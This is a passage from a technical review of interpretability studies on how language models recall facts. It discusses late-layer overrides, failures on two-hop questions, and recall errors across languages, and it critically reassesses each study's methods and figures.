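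Two experiments support this reading. When Deng copied a middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt, the model tended to produce the wrong word, so the wrong lead wasn't just an artifact of the lens, though the logit lens did exaggerate the effect about thirtyfold in Llama-3. Deng then removed the contributions of the last 15% of the layers in a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but the answer changed for 11% of the pairs in the third of pairs with the largest dips and for none in the third with the smallest. On another set of texts, about who did what to whom, the shares were 29% and 3%.

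The texts contain everything needed for the answer, so this is evidence about reading, not recall. Both this evidence and that from Jiang and colleagues come from selected samples. Deng's models nearly always end up right, so a wrong word that leads midway is almost always replaced by the correct one, which counts as a rescue. Jiang and colleagues looked for the correct word in runs that ended wrong, so any lead it had was later lost, which counts as an override. Both patterns could come from the same process, in which the leading word often changes before the output, sometimes to the correct word and sometimes away from it.

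### Contrasting the layers

If later layers mostly improve on earlier ones, it might help to amplify what they change. This is the idea behind DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its basic form, it scores each candidate word by

score = log p(word after the last layer) − log p(word after an early layer)

and so favors words whose probability has grown most on the way up. Suppose an early layer gives "Toronto" 2% and "Ottawa" 0.1%, and the last layer gives them 45% and 30%. "Toronto" has grown by a factor of 22.5 and "Ottawa" by a factor of 300, so the scores are about 3.1 and 5.7, and DoLa picks "Ottawa".

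When the late layers override a correct answer, DoLa's effect depends on which earlier layer it contrasts with the last one. Suppose "Ottawa" leads "Toronto" by 60% to 20% in the earlier layer, but by the last layer the probability of "Ottawa" has halved and that of "Toronto" has more than doubled. "Ottawa" then scores −0.7 and "Toronto" 0.8, so DoLa would strengthen the change that caused the error. It can help only if the earlier layer comes before extraction, when "Toronto" is ahead because of a general association.

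In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the version that selects its own contrast layer nearly always selected one of the first two, which avoids the problem. The share of questions for which the model scored the true option highest rose from 22.2% to 27.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.4% to 22.8% for Mistral-7B, and only from 19.0% to 19.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains don't show that DoLa undid any overrides, because weakening a misconception that was ahead in every layer would also produce them.

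In the same paper, Gao reports that between 27% (Mistral) and 93% (Pythia) of correct answers never enter the top ten before the last layer. For Qwen2.5-7B the share is 86%, and no correct answer ranks first in an intermediate layer. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network. If these findings hold, they would leave little room for late overrides.

The measure can't support this conclusion because it counts an answer that never surfaces as one that surfaces in the last layer. Gao looked up the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model could produce it. These models chose the true option only about a fifth of the time, so many of the answers counted as late may never have surfaced.

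Gao's control experiment shows that the late share is highest when a model doesn't have the answer. On a sentiment task, where the answer is in the text, Qwen2.5-7B had a late share of only 0.5%, which Gao takes as a sign that late emergence is specific to facts. But Pythia and Gemma had late shares of 100%, and Gao leaves them out of the comparison because they can't do the task without examples.

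The published averages imply that answers that surfaced early first entered the top ten, on average, around layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other studies locate attribute extraction at roughly the same depth.

The measure also tracks only the first token of the answer. TruthfulQA's answers are often whole sentences, so this token can be "The" or "No", which has little to do with the fact. Gao found similar results for later tokens in 100 questions, but that check doesn't address answers the model never gives. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is more likely to answer in the expected form, had a late share of 37% instead of 86%.

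The 78% that Jiang and colleagues report for successful runs is a better guide because it covers only answers the model went on to give. In their model and with their prompts, the correct word usually ranks first before the last layer, so it could lose that rank in a later layer.

### The missing base rate

We can't interpret the 31% from the failed runs without knowing how often any plausible word is the top prediction in the middle layers but not at the output. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure this, because they tracked only the correct answer and the one the model gave.

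Shuffling the correct answers among the subjects within each relation could help show whether the model recalled the fact before the late layers overrode it. Suppose 100 failed prompts ask for a continent, "Europe" is correct for half of them, and the middle layers rank "Europe" first whatever the subject is. The correct answer then ranks first in 50% of the failures without any recall of the subject. After a random shuffle, "Europe" is still the assigned answer for half of the prompts, so the shuffled share is also 50%. Only the excess over the shuffled share would be evidence that the model had extracted the fact. For capitals, the shuffled share should be close to zero because almost every country has a different answer.

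Shuffling wouldn't account for wrong words associated with the subject, like "Toronto". For those, a tester would have to count how often such a word ranks first midway through successful runs before "Ottawa" overtakes it. If that happens about as often as a wrong word overtakes "Ottawa" in failed runs, late changes in the top-ranked word are a normal part of recall and don't explain why some runs fail.

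In the published averages, even at the best layer for each relation, the correct word was not yet the top prediction in 22% of the successful runs, so later layers must have moved it there. Suppose these averages apply to a model that answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly. Stopping it at an intermediate layer would correct at most 12 or 13 of its 40 wrong answers and spoil at least 13 of its 60 right ones. Cutting off the late layers for every prompt would therefore gain nothing, and a useful repair would have to detect the runs in which those layers do harm.

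## Two-hop questions and facts resolved too late

Late layers can spoil an answer that was right midway, but a model can also run out of layers before it works one out. This can happen with two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The prompt doesn't name Lennon, so the model has to produce this middle entity internally before it can look up the second fact.

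Models fail about 40% of two-hop questions whose two parts they can answer separately, according to an estimate by Press and colleagues cited in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

One explanation is timing, because each vector passes through the layers only once. Suppose a 32-layer model stores the link from Lennon to Ono in the MLP weights of layers 5 to 18. If the vector at "Imagine" contains Lennon by layer 9, layers 10 to 18 can still add Ono, and attention heads can carry her name to "is". If Lennon appears only at layer 20, the layers that store the link have already run, so the model fails even though it stores both facts and got the first one right. Written reasoning avoids the problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters at layer 1.

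### When each step appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation on six models, using 82,020 two-hop questions built from the database Wikidata. For each model, they dropped questions it could answer without combining the facts. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite answering each part correctly on its own, so the errors in the second group are recall failures rather than missing facts.

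They detected the middle entity with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to translate a vector into words. They copied the vector at "Imagine" from one layer into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ends in "x", where it replaced the vector for "x". If the model continued with "John Lennon", they counted Lennon as present in the layer the vector came from. They looked for the final answer the same way, using the vector at the last token, "is". The table gives the share of runs in which they found each entity and the average layer where it first appeared.

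| Model | Layers | Middle entity, right runs | Middle entity, wrong runs | Final answer, right runs | Final answer, wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
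| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

The order fits the explanation. In every model the middle entity appears first, on average, and the final answer follows some layers later.

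The evidence that the middle entity appears late in wrong runs is much weaker. In Llama 3 8B, it appears three layers later in wrong runs than in correct ones, but the delay is only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the entity appears slightly earlier in wrong runs. These averages exclude the 22 to 59% of wrong runs in which Patchscopes never detected the entity.

Patchscopes may also make the steps appear earlier than they occur. A vector copied into a low layer of the second prompt passes through more layers, which could finish identifying the performer of "Imagine" before the original run has done so. This extra processing could partly explain the surprising result in the last column, that the correct answer appears in 33 to 65% of the wrong runs. If it doesn't, many of these runs completed the second step and then lost the answer, which would make them closer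 to late overrides.

Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" and used this, along with other signs, to determine when information moved between the two positions. In five of the six models, the transfer came earlier in wrong runs, as if the heads had copied the vector before it was ready. But in right runs they counted a block as effective only if the model lost the correct answer, while in wrong runs they counted any change in the text. The looser rule for wrong runs could by itself make the transfer look earlier.

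### Back-patching

If the second step fails because the useful layers have already run, running them again should help. In back-patching, the experimenter saves a vector from a high layer, reruns the same prompt, and puts the saved vector into a lower layer at the same position. For example, the vector at "is" from layer 20 might go into layer 8. Layers 9 to 20 then run again on a vector that already contains whatever the model had computed about Lennon by layer 20.

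For 32 to 66% of the wrong runs, depending on the model, Biran and colleagues found a back-patch at "Imagine" that produced the correct answer. At "is", they found one for 36 to 62%. Llama 2 13B had the lowest share at both positions.

These figures overstate what a repair would achieve, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. Suppose each of three layer pairs corrects a different 100 out of 300 wrong answers. Counting a success by any pair gives 100%, but a repair has to use one pair, chosen without knowing the answer, and each pair corrects only 33%.

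A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so luck can also produce correct answers. If every pair independently had a 0.2% chance of producing the correct answer to a given question, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶ = 63% of questions. Neighboring layers hold similar vectors, so real pairs aren't independent and luck would produce fewer successes than this. Lucky successes should still be more common for questions with few plausible answers, such as those about countries. The 80-layer model also has 3,160 pairs to try per question, so its 57% is hard to compare with the 41% for Llama 2 7B.

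The same counting rule explains why back-patching appears to do no harm. The reported success rate is 100% on questions the model already answered correctly, but this means only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer. Using the same pair for every question could still make many of those answers wrong.

A better estimate would come from choosing one pair of layers on half of the questions and applying it to the other half, including questions the model already answered correctly. Biran and colleagues don't report a score for a fixed pair. They present back-patching as a method of analysis, not a practical way to run a model, and leave the choice of layers to future work. To measure how often back-patching succeeds by chance, a tester could pick a wrong answer in advance, such as the spouse of another musician, and count how often at least one pair produces it.

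In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at "is" tended to move vectors from upper layers to low ones, as the timing explanation predicts. Successful patches at "Imagine" more often took vectors from low layers, so they probably helped the model finish the first step instead of giving it time for the second.

### The middle entity as a rival answer

A model that has found the middle entity may output it instead of the final answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. They compared three candidate answers in 568 cases involving three people. Llama 2 7B ranked the correct answer highest in 52.3% of cases, the middle entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the spouse of the first person (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%.

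Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to both timing and competition between the two answers. The vector at "mother" is the same whether the text continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is", and in the upper layers it already favors "Maria". In wrong runs, heads at the end of the prompt copy heavily from this vector around layer 28. The three or so remaining layers raise the score of "Leopold", because upper layers also store some facts, but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the idea that late layers lack the second fact.

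Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the errors of Llama-2 7B on 200 two-hop examples:

- In 36%, the model stopped at the middle entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France".
- In 15%, the middle entity seemed to get lost, and the answer was merely of the right type.
- In 14%, the model gave something close to the middle entity, such as "Los Angeles" for the capital of the United States.
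- In 12%, it took a shortcut from the subject. The home country of Giorgio Chinaglia's sport became "Italy", which is the footballer's own country.

They describe a middle entity that is resolved too late only for the third group. Their evidence is a logit-lens plot of one example, where the entity appears in the last layer. The shares are based on the wording of the answers, so they can't be used to tell how often timing was the cause.

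Their interventions are stronger evidence that the middle entity matters. Removing its words from the vector at the last position in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the correct final answer, while removing random words had almost no effect.

A method called CREME was then used to try to repair the errors. It first runs the second half of the question with the middle entity named, for example "The nationality of Edgar Allan Poe is". It then edits one attention layer, around layer 18 or 19, so that the two-hop prompt produces the same attention output as this easier one. After the edit, the correct answer scored higher than the model's original wrong answer on 87.5% of the edited questions, up from 59.5%, and on 52.9% of reworded versions, up from 35.7%. The initial 59.5% is oddly high for questions selected because the model got them wrong, probably because the scoring averages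 probabilities over all the tokens of an answer. These figures are therefore not accuracies.

One edit concerned the nationality of the creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin. It also changed the model's answer about where the creator died, from "Paris" to "Baltimore", which suggests that the model was now using Poe as the creator. But the copied attention output may already have contained "American", which could by itself favor an American city. The method also needs someone to supply the middle entity, which the model was supposed to find.

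### Why a fact may need storing at two depths

In a large model, nobody knows exactly which layers store the link from Lennon to Ono. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with many two-hop combinations drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a combination during training.

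The model fit its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts from the larger group. Accuracy on these approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of facts from the 5% group stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

The logit lens and patching showed that the lower layers look up the first fact and identify the middle entity by layer 5. The upper layers then look up the second fact, which they can do only if their own weights contain it. Training pushes them to store a fact only if it serves as the second step in some training example. The lower layers can answer direct questions about the remaining facts, so those need to be stored only there. In the failed combinations, the layer-5 vectors contained the correct middle entity and the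 second relation, but the upper layers had not stored the second fact.

Two further experiments support this. The model could compare two entities, for instance by age, even when it had never seen the relevant facts used in a comparison. The two lookups don't depend on each other in this task, so the lower layers can do both at once. Wang and colleagues also made layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4, which made every fact available at both depths. With this change, the model slowly learned to combine facts from the 5% group as well.

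Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and separated the two steps. In the table, "practiced" means the fact is in the group used in two-hop training. The last column gives results for a looped model, which runs four layers twice with the same weights.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Reaches 100% | 100% |
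| Unpracticed | Practiced | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Stays near chance | 97% |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Stays near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact has to be practiced, as expected if the upper layers need their own copy of it. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, looped models reached 74 to 79% in the third case and 62 to 66% in the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues describe the fault a little differently. For a direct question, the answer is already present by layer 5, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on and never learn to look up the fact themselves. Retraining just the upper layers on single unpracticed facts, presented as internal vectors, repaired much of the failure without any two-hop examples. That result fits both descriptions, because the retraining also gives the upper layers the missing copy of each fact.

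They also found that the standard model represents the same entity very differently at different depths. The layer-5 vector for a middle entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer-1 vector for the same entity as input, compared with 0.81 in the looped model. A failed back-patch may therefore mean that the lower layers store the fact but couldn't use a vector in that form.

Large models may store well-known facts at several depths, because ordinary text mentions those facts in many kinds of sentence, including some that need them as a second step. Upper layers can hold facts, as the attention heads of GPT-2 XL do. Rare facts are more likely to be stored only in early layers, but the experiments with invented facts can't show how often that happens.

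### Whether newer models still fail

The failure isn't limited to small or old models. In *Back Attention*, four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, scored only 6.5 to 11.5% on Biran and colleagues' questions, though they may have lacked some of the facts. Adding a small trained component that lets layer 6 read vectors from higher layers raised the scores to between 37.0 and 47.8%. Some of the gain could come from the training, and training a similar component that reads only layer 6 would show how much.

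*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out missing facts as the cause of failure by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. The need for two copies would explain this difference when the familiar fact is the second step, since ordinary training could have stored that fact in the upper layers.

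Models can struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asks for the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The models trained for the study had up to 8 billion weights and saw up to a trillion tokens of text. Only the largest transformers beat guessing, at about 50% accuracy, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Because the prompt supplies the facts, a missing copy in the upper layers can't explain these failures.

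None of these results settles whether the frontier models of 2026 still fail when they answer without thinking, and a high score on familiar questions wouldn't either. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text, without working out the year. Their test therefore leaves out questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues' filter is weaker because it catches a shortcut only if the shortened prompt also triggers it. Some of their correct runs may therefore not have involved two steps.

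## Why a fact known in English is lost in another language

Llama-2 7B answers "Ottawa" when asked in English for the capital of Canada, but when asked in Chinese it answers with the Chinese word for Toronto. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) traces errors like this to the last few layers of the network.

On this account, recall in a multilingual model has one more step than recall in English. The model's middle layers work out the relation and the attribute in a form that is nearly the same for every language. The logit lens often shows this form as an English word, here "Ottawa". The last layers then turn this form into a word in the language of the question, a step known as conversion. A wrong answer in Chinese could therefore come from failing to find the attribute or failing to convert it.

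### Which steps the languages share

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used activation patching to find where in a model the language of a question matters. They studied XGLM (7.5 billion weights), EuroLLM (9 billion weights), and mT5, which reads the question with a separate network. They tested only facts that the models recalled correctly.

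They took the vector at the last token of an English prompt and put it into a prompt in another language, at the same layer and position. Suppose the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the Spanish one for the capital of the United Kingdom. The patched run could give four answers:

| Answer | What the English vector contained |
|---|---|
| Londres | Neither the language nor the attribute |
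| London | The language, but not yet the attribute |
| París | The attribute, but not the language |
| Paris | Both |

Patches at some layers often produced answers like "London" but rarely answers like "París". The output language therefore reaches the last position before the attribute does in these models.

In another experiment, the two prompts had the same subject but different relations, such as the capital of France in English and the official language of France in Spanish. Patching the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM often produced "París", which combines the English prompt's relation with the Spanish prompt's language. So the relation arrives first, then the language, and then the attribute. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time.

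These results also show that the languages share subject enrichment. A vector built from an English prompt can extract the right attribute from a Spanish subject, which would be unlikely to work if the model represented Spanish subjects in a different form. But extraction already depends on the output language.

This order doesn't fit the idea that the answer forms first and the last layers convert it into the output language. If a language-neutral "Paris" existed at some layer, the first experiment should often have produced "París". The difference may come from the models, since Llama models were trained on proportionally much less text in other languages, and Fierro and colleagues didn't test them. Running the same experiment on Llama-2 would help settle this.

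### Errors on facts known in English

Wang and colleagues built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:". They tested Llama-2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text but 31.3% of BLOOM's.

One study compared vectors at the last token across languages to find the stages of recall. For the same fact in two languages, the similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. Around layer 9, vectors for questions about different relations became less similar. From layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, vectors for different attributes of the same relation also became less similar, while vectors for the same fact stayed similar in every language.

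That similarity began to decline at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM. At the same layers, the English form of the correct answer began to fall in the logit lens's ranking, while the form in the question's language kept rising. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the start of conversion.

Wang and colleagues then looked at facts that a model got right in English and wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in rank in the middle layers much as it did in successful runs, but a wrong word in the question's language overtook it near the end. For example, when the model was asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, "Amsterdam" ranked high in the middle layers, but the model answered "La Haya" (The Hague). They conclude that the model fails mainly when converting the answer into the question's language.

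The evidence consists of average ranks and individual examples, so it doesn't show what share of the errors follows this pattern. The examples also look more like the late overrides that happen within English too than like failures of translation, because neither "Toronto" for "Ottawa" nor "The Hague" for "Amsterdam" is a mistranslation.

### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers spoil the answer, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear map

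f(h) = W·h + b

which predicts the final vector from the vector h at an earlier layer. They fitted one map per language, using 25 correctly answered facts for each relation. The map starts from layer 30 in Llama-2 and layer 21 in BLOOM.

| Accuracy | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, shortcut | BLOOM, original | BLOOM, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% | 35.5% | 43.9% |
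| Average of all tested languages | 71.5% | 76.1% | 43.2% | 51.7% |

The shortcut improved accuracy in every language, including English. Better conversion can't explain the English gain, because an answer that already decodes as English in the middle layers needs no conversion for an English question. We can therefore use English as a control. In Llama-2, English gained 3.7 points and the other languages gained 4.7 on average, which leaves about one point specific to the other languages. In BLOOM, English gained more than the others (11.4 points against 7.9).

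In Llama-2, Japanese and Chinese gained about 7.5 points each, twice as much as English. Some of that gain could come from repairing the conversion into those languages, although both also started lower and had more room to improve. Some may also come from removing the damping that Lv and colleagues found in the last MLP layer of the model's chat version.

The shortcut also leaves much of Llama-2's conversion in place, because conversion starts around layer 28 and the map is applied only at layer 30. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose a scaling factor for each language to maximize accuracy and tested on the whole dataset, including the facts they had used to fit the map.

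### Errors where the English answer never appears

*Lost in Multilinguality* leaves out facts that the model gets wrong in English. *Paths Not Taken* includes them and attributes most errors to an earlier step. It tests Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, on 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 prompts. The model answered 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly.

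The team applied the logit lens to the errors at layer 21, where the English answer leads most clearly in successful runs. The top word was the correct English answer in 21.7% of the errors, which the team attributes to conversion. It attributes the other 78.3% to recall. The counts per 1,000 prompts are as follows.

| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answer leads at layer 21 | 161 | 171 | 332 |
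| English answer doesn't lead | 52 | 616 | 668 |
| Total | 213 | 787 | 1,000 |

When the English answer ranks first midway through the model, the final answer is correct 48% of the time, compared with 8% when it doesn't. But about a quarter of the correct answers came from runs where it didn't rank first. In those runs, either the lens missed the English answer or the model didn't need one.

The share of errors with the English answer in first place also depends on the layer. It is only 12% at layer 20, stays at 22 to 25% from layer 21 to layer 25, then jumps to 51% at layer 26. Some of these matches may be accidental, because the team counted any token that forms part of the correct answer, so "a" would match "mammal".

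The relation has a weaker effect in other languages than in English, which is one sign of a problem with recall. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top prediction for 43% of the English prompts but only 33% of the prompts in other languages. Removing the five attention heads that matter most for each relation in English sharply reduced accuracy on the prompts in other languages that the model had answered correctly, but made little difference to the ones it had got wrong. The model apparently uses the same heads in every language when recall succeeds and uses them too little when it fails.

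### Two added vectors

The team tried to repair each step by adding a vector to the residual stream at the last position. The translation vector targets conversion. When asked directly to translate the correct answers from English, the model managed 56.1% of them, so it seemed to have more skill than it was using. The team computed

translation vector = average vector on translation prompts − average vector on recall prompts

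at layer 21, over all languages and relations together. Adding it is meant to push the model toward the processing it uses for translation.

The recall vector targets the earlier step. It is twice the average vector at layer 3 for prompts that begin with five worked examples. The table gives the results on a held-out test set.

| Vector added | English answer midway | Correct conversion | Accuracy, other languages | Accuracy, English |
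|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 39.6% | 20.1% | 61.3% |
| Translation | 33.5% | 67.7% | 31.5% | 58.9% |
| Recall | 51.6% | 61.1% | 39.4% | 72.2% |
| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% | 41.2% | 63.7% |

Correct conversion is the share of prompts that end in the right answer, among those where the English answer appears midway through the model. The 39.6% average weights all five languages equally. Weighting these prompts equally instead gives about 49%, because French and Spanish have more of them and higher conversion rates. The paper reports an average gain of 19 points from both vectors, slightly less than the 21 points in this table.

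The improvement is large, but the vectors don't act on separate steps. The recall vector raised correct conversion almost as much as the translation vector did, and using both raised accuracy by less than two points over the recall vector alone. The recall vector also improved English results by 11 points, so part of what it fixes isn't specific to other languages.

Both vectors might work partly by prompting the model to give a short answer straight away. The translation prompts and the worked examples both call for one, and *Paths Not Taken* looked for the answer in the very next token. In the test set, the English answer was the leading candidate midway through the model for about 45 Chinese prompts, but none of them ended in a correct answer. That is strange for a model that can translate, unless it was starting its answer with some other word. With the translation vector, conversion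 to a correct answer in Chinese rose to 67.2%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors, which also fits this explanation. Grading the model's full answers would show how many of the failures are real.

Answers that are spelled the same in both languages don't account for the gain. They make up about 18% of the answers for English and French, and about 19% for English and Spanish. Excluding them, correct conversion over all prompts still rose from 49.2% to 65.9%.

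### Why the two studies blame different steps

Wang and colleagues selected facts that the model knows in English, which excludes many recall failures from their analysis. In *Paths Not Taken*, Llama-3.2-3B answered 61.3% of the English test prompts correctly, so an estimated 387 of every 1,000 prompts in other languages concern facts that it also gets wrong in English.

Suppose all 387 belong to the 616 errors in which the English answer never led. Dropping them leaves 229 of those errors and the 171 blamed on conversion, so conversion would account for 171 of 400 errors, or 43%. That is the highest share this selection could produce, about twice the original 22%. Selection therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but even at 43%, conversion wouldn't be the main cause in this model.

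The rest probably comes from the measurements and the prompts. An answer that ranks third midway through the model contributes to a good average rank in the first study but counts as a failure of recall in the second. KLAR's prompts end with "The answer is:", which invites an immediate answer, whereas the second study's prompts are unfinished sentences. The models also differ, and Llama-2 answers far more of its questions correctly.

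### What a first token can hide

Many studies count an answer as correct if its first token is right. This is risky in any language, but especially in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into small pieces. In an example from Wang and colleagues, BLOOM was asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on and answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both names begin with the same token, so first-token scoring would mark the wrong answer as correct.

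The problem is worse if a tokenizer splits rare characters into bytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, and up to 4,096 characters can share the first one, so a match on that byte does little to identify the answer.

First-token scoring can also reject correct answers. A French answer might start with an article, and a Chinese one with a quotation mark or a different name for the same thing. If such openings are more common in one language than in another, the model can score lower in that language even when it knows the same facts in both.

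Wang and colleagues graded the whole answer when measuring accuracy. Their rank curves can't do this, because the logit lens predicts only one token at a time. A common English answer is often a single token, while its Chinese equivalent may need several. A good rank for the first token of the Chinese word is therefore weaker evidence than a good rank for the English word, and comparing the two curves can mislead readers about when conversion happens.

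### Whether the model thinks in English

In Llama-2, most of the words that the lens decodes from the middle-to-upper layers are English, whatever the language of the question. An earlier study by Wendler and colleagues found the same in other tasks and concluded that the model uses English as an internal pivot. *Paths Not Taken* adopts this view and describes recall as a process in English followed by translation.

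In BLOOM, by contrast, the middle-to-upper layers decode to a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages, even when the question is in Chinese. Wang and colleagues conclude that multilingual models use their own concept space, which needn't match any one language.

The lens can't distinguish between these views because it expresses every vector as tokens, and a language-neutral concept has no token of its own. A vector that represents the city of Ottawa in general would therefore decode as a word in some language, most likely English in a model whose training text was 90% English. Removing attention heads can't distinguish between the views either. It shows that different languages use the same parts of the network, which would be true of a shared concept space as well as an English one.

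English words with two meanings could provide a better test. Suppose a Chinese question asks which instrument a musician plays, and the English answer is "organ". If the model sometimes answers with the Chinese word for a bodily organ, the answer must have passed through something very like the English word. If such errors almost never occur, even for words with a common second meaning, the answer more likely passed through a concept shared by both languages. Neither study reports how often these errors occur.

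### Failures before conversion

Some errors may start with the subject's name. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that models often fail to map a subject's or attribute's names in different languages to the same concept. When they added the subject's English name to prompts in other languages, accuracy and consistency rose substantially. The English name can't directly help the model convert its answer into the other language, so the gain suggests that the failure is in enrichment. In the Canada example, a tester could leave the question in Chinese and add only the word "Canada".

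A model may also have no shared fact to convert. In controlled experiments, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that models can store a fact separately for each language, and that this separation begins very early in training. A model could then store a fact in English but not in Chinese. The error in Chinese would be an encoding failure, and a correct English answer would not show that the model stores the fact in a form it could use in Chinese.

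Real models probably do both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* that transfer from English lets a model recall some facts that are rare in another language. But the transfer was limited in scale and mostly involved relations with named entities.

### Newer models and languages with less text

The inconsistency persists in newer models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. It collected 20 open-ended answers about each fact in each language, translated them into English, and compared how often each answer occurred. The distribution of answers differed systematically between languages, though this evidence comes only from questioning the models.

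*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) studied how models, including some with 64 to 95 layers, judge whether claims are true. For claims in languages other than English, probes separated true from false with an AUC of 0.76 in the lowest 30% of the layers and about 0.90 above that, so the information was present well before the output. This only hints at how recall works in larger networks, because the models had to judge an answer rather than recall one.

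The best comparison for languages with little training text comes from *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026). They wrote multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages, on which guessing would score 25%. They tested two models with about 7 billion weights, OLMo-2, which is trained mainly on English, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5. OLMo-2 scored 46.7% in nine widely used languages and 37.5% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Qwen-2.5 scored 54.2% and 42.3% in the same two groups. The share of facts answered correctly in all 12 languages was only 1.7% for OLMo-2 and 5.3% for Qwen-2.5.

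The table shows how several kinds of further training changed accuracy on open questions from KLAR in seven of the training languages.

| Further training | OLMo-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| On correct multiple-choice answers | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| With the model's English behavior as the guide | +11.8 | +5.6 |
| With rewards for correct answers, pooled over all 12 languages | +8.4 | +9.4 |
| On the same talks in several languages | −7.5 | −8.8 |

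Using English as the guide worked best for the model trained mainly on English, while the pooled rewards, which favor no language, worked best for the multilingual model. This fits the idea that English has a special role in only some models.

The last row doesn't fit well with the view that conversion is the main problem. Training on talks paired with their translations should teach a model which words correspond, yet recall got worse in both models. The talks may also have changed how the models phrase their answers, as the medical questions did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so the drop doesn't rule out a problem with conversion. But it suggests that more practice with translated text isn't enough to recover the facts.

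## Checking a diagnosis by repairing the model

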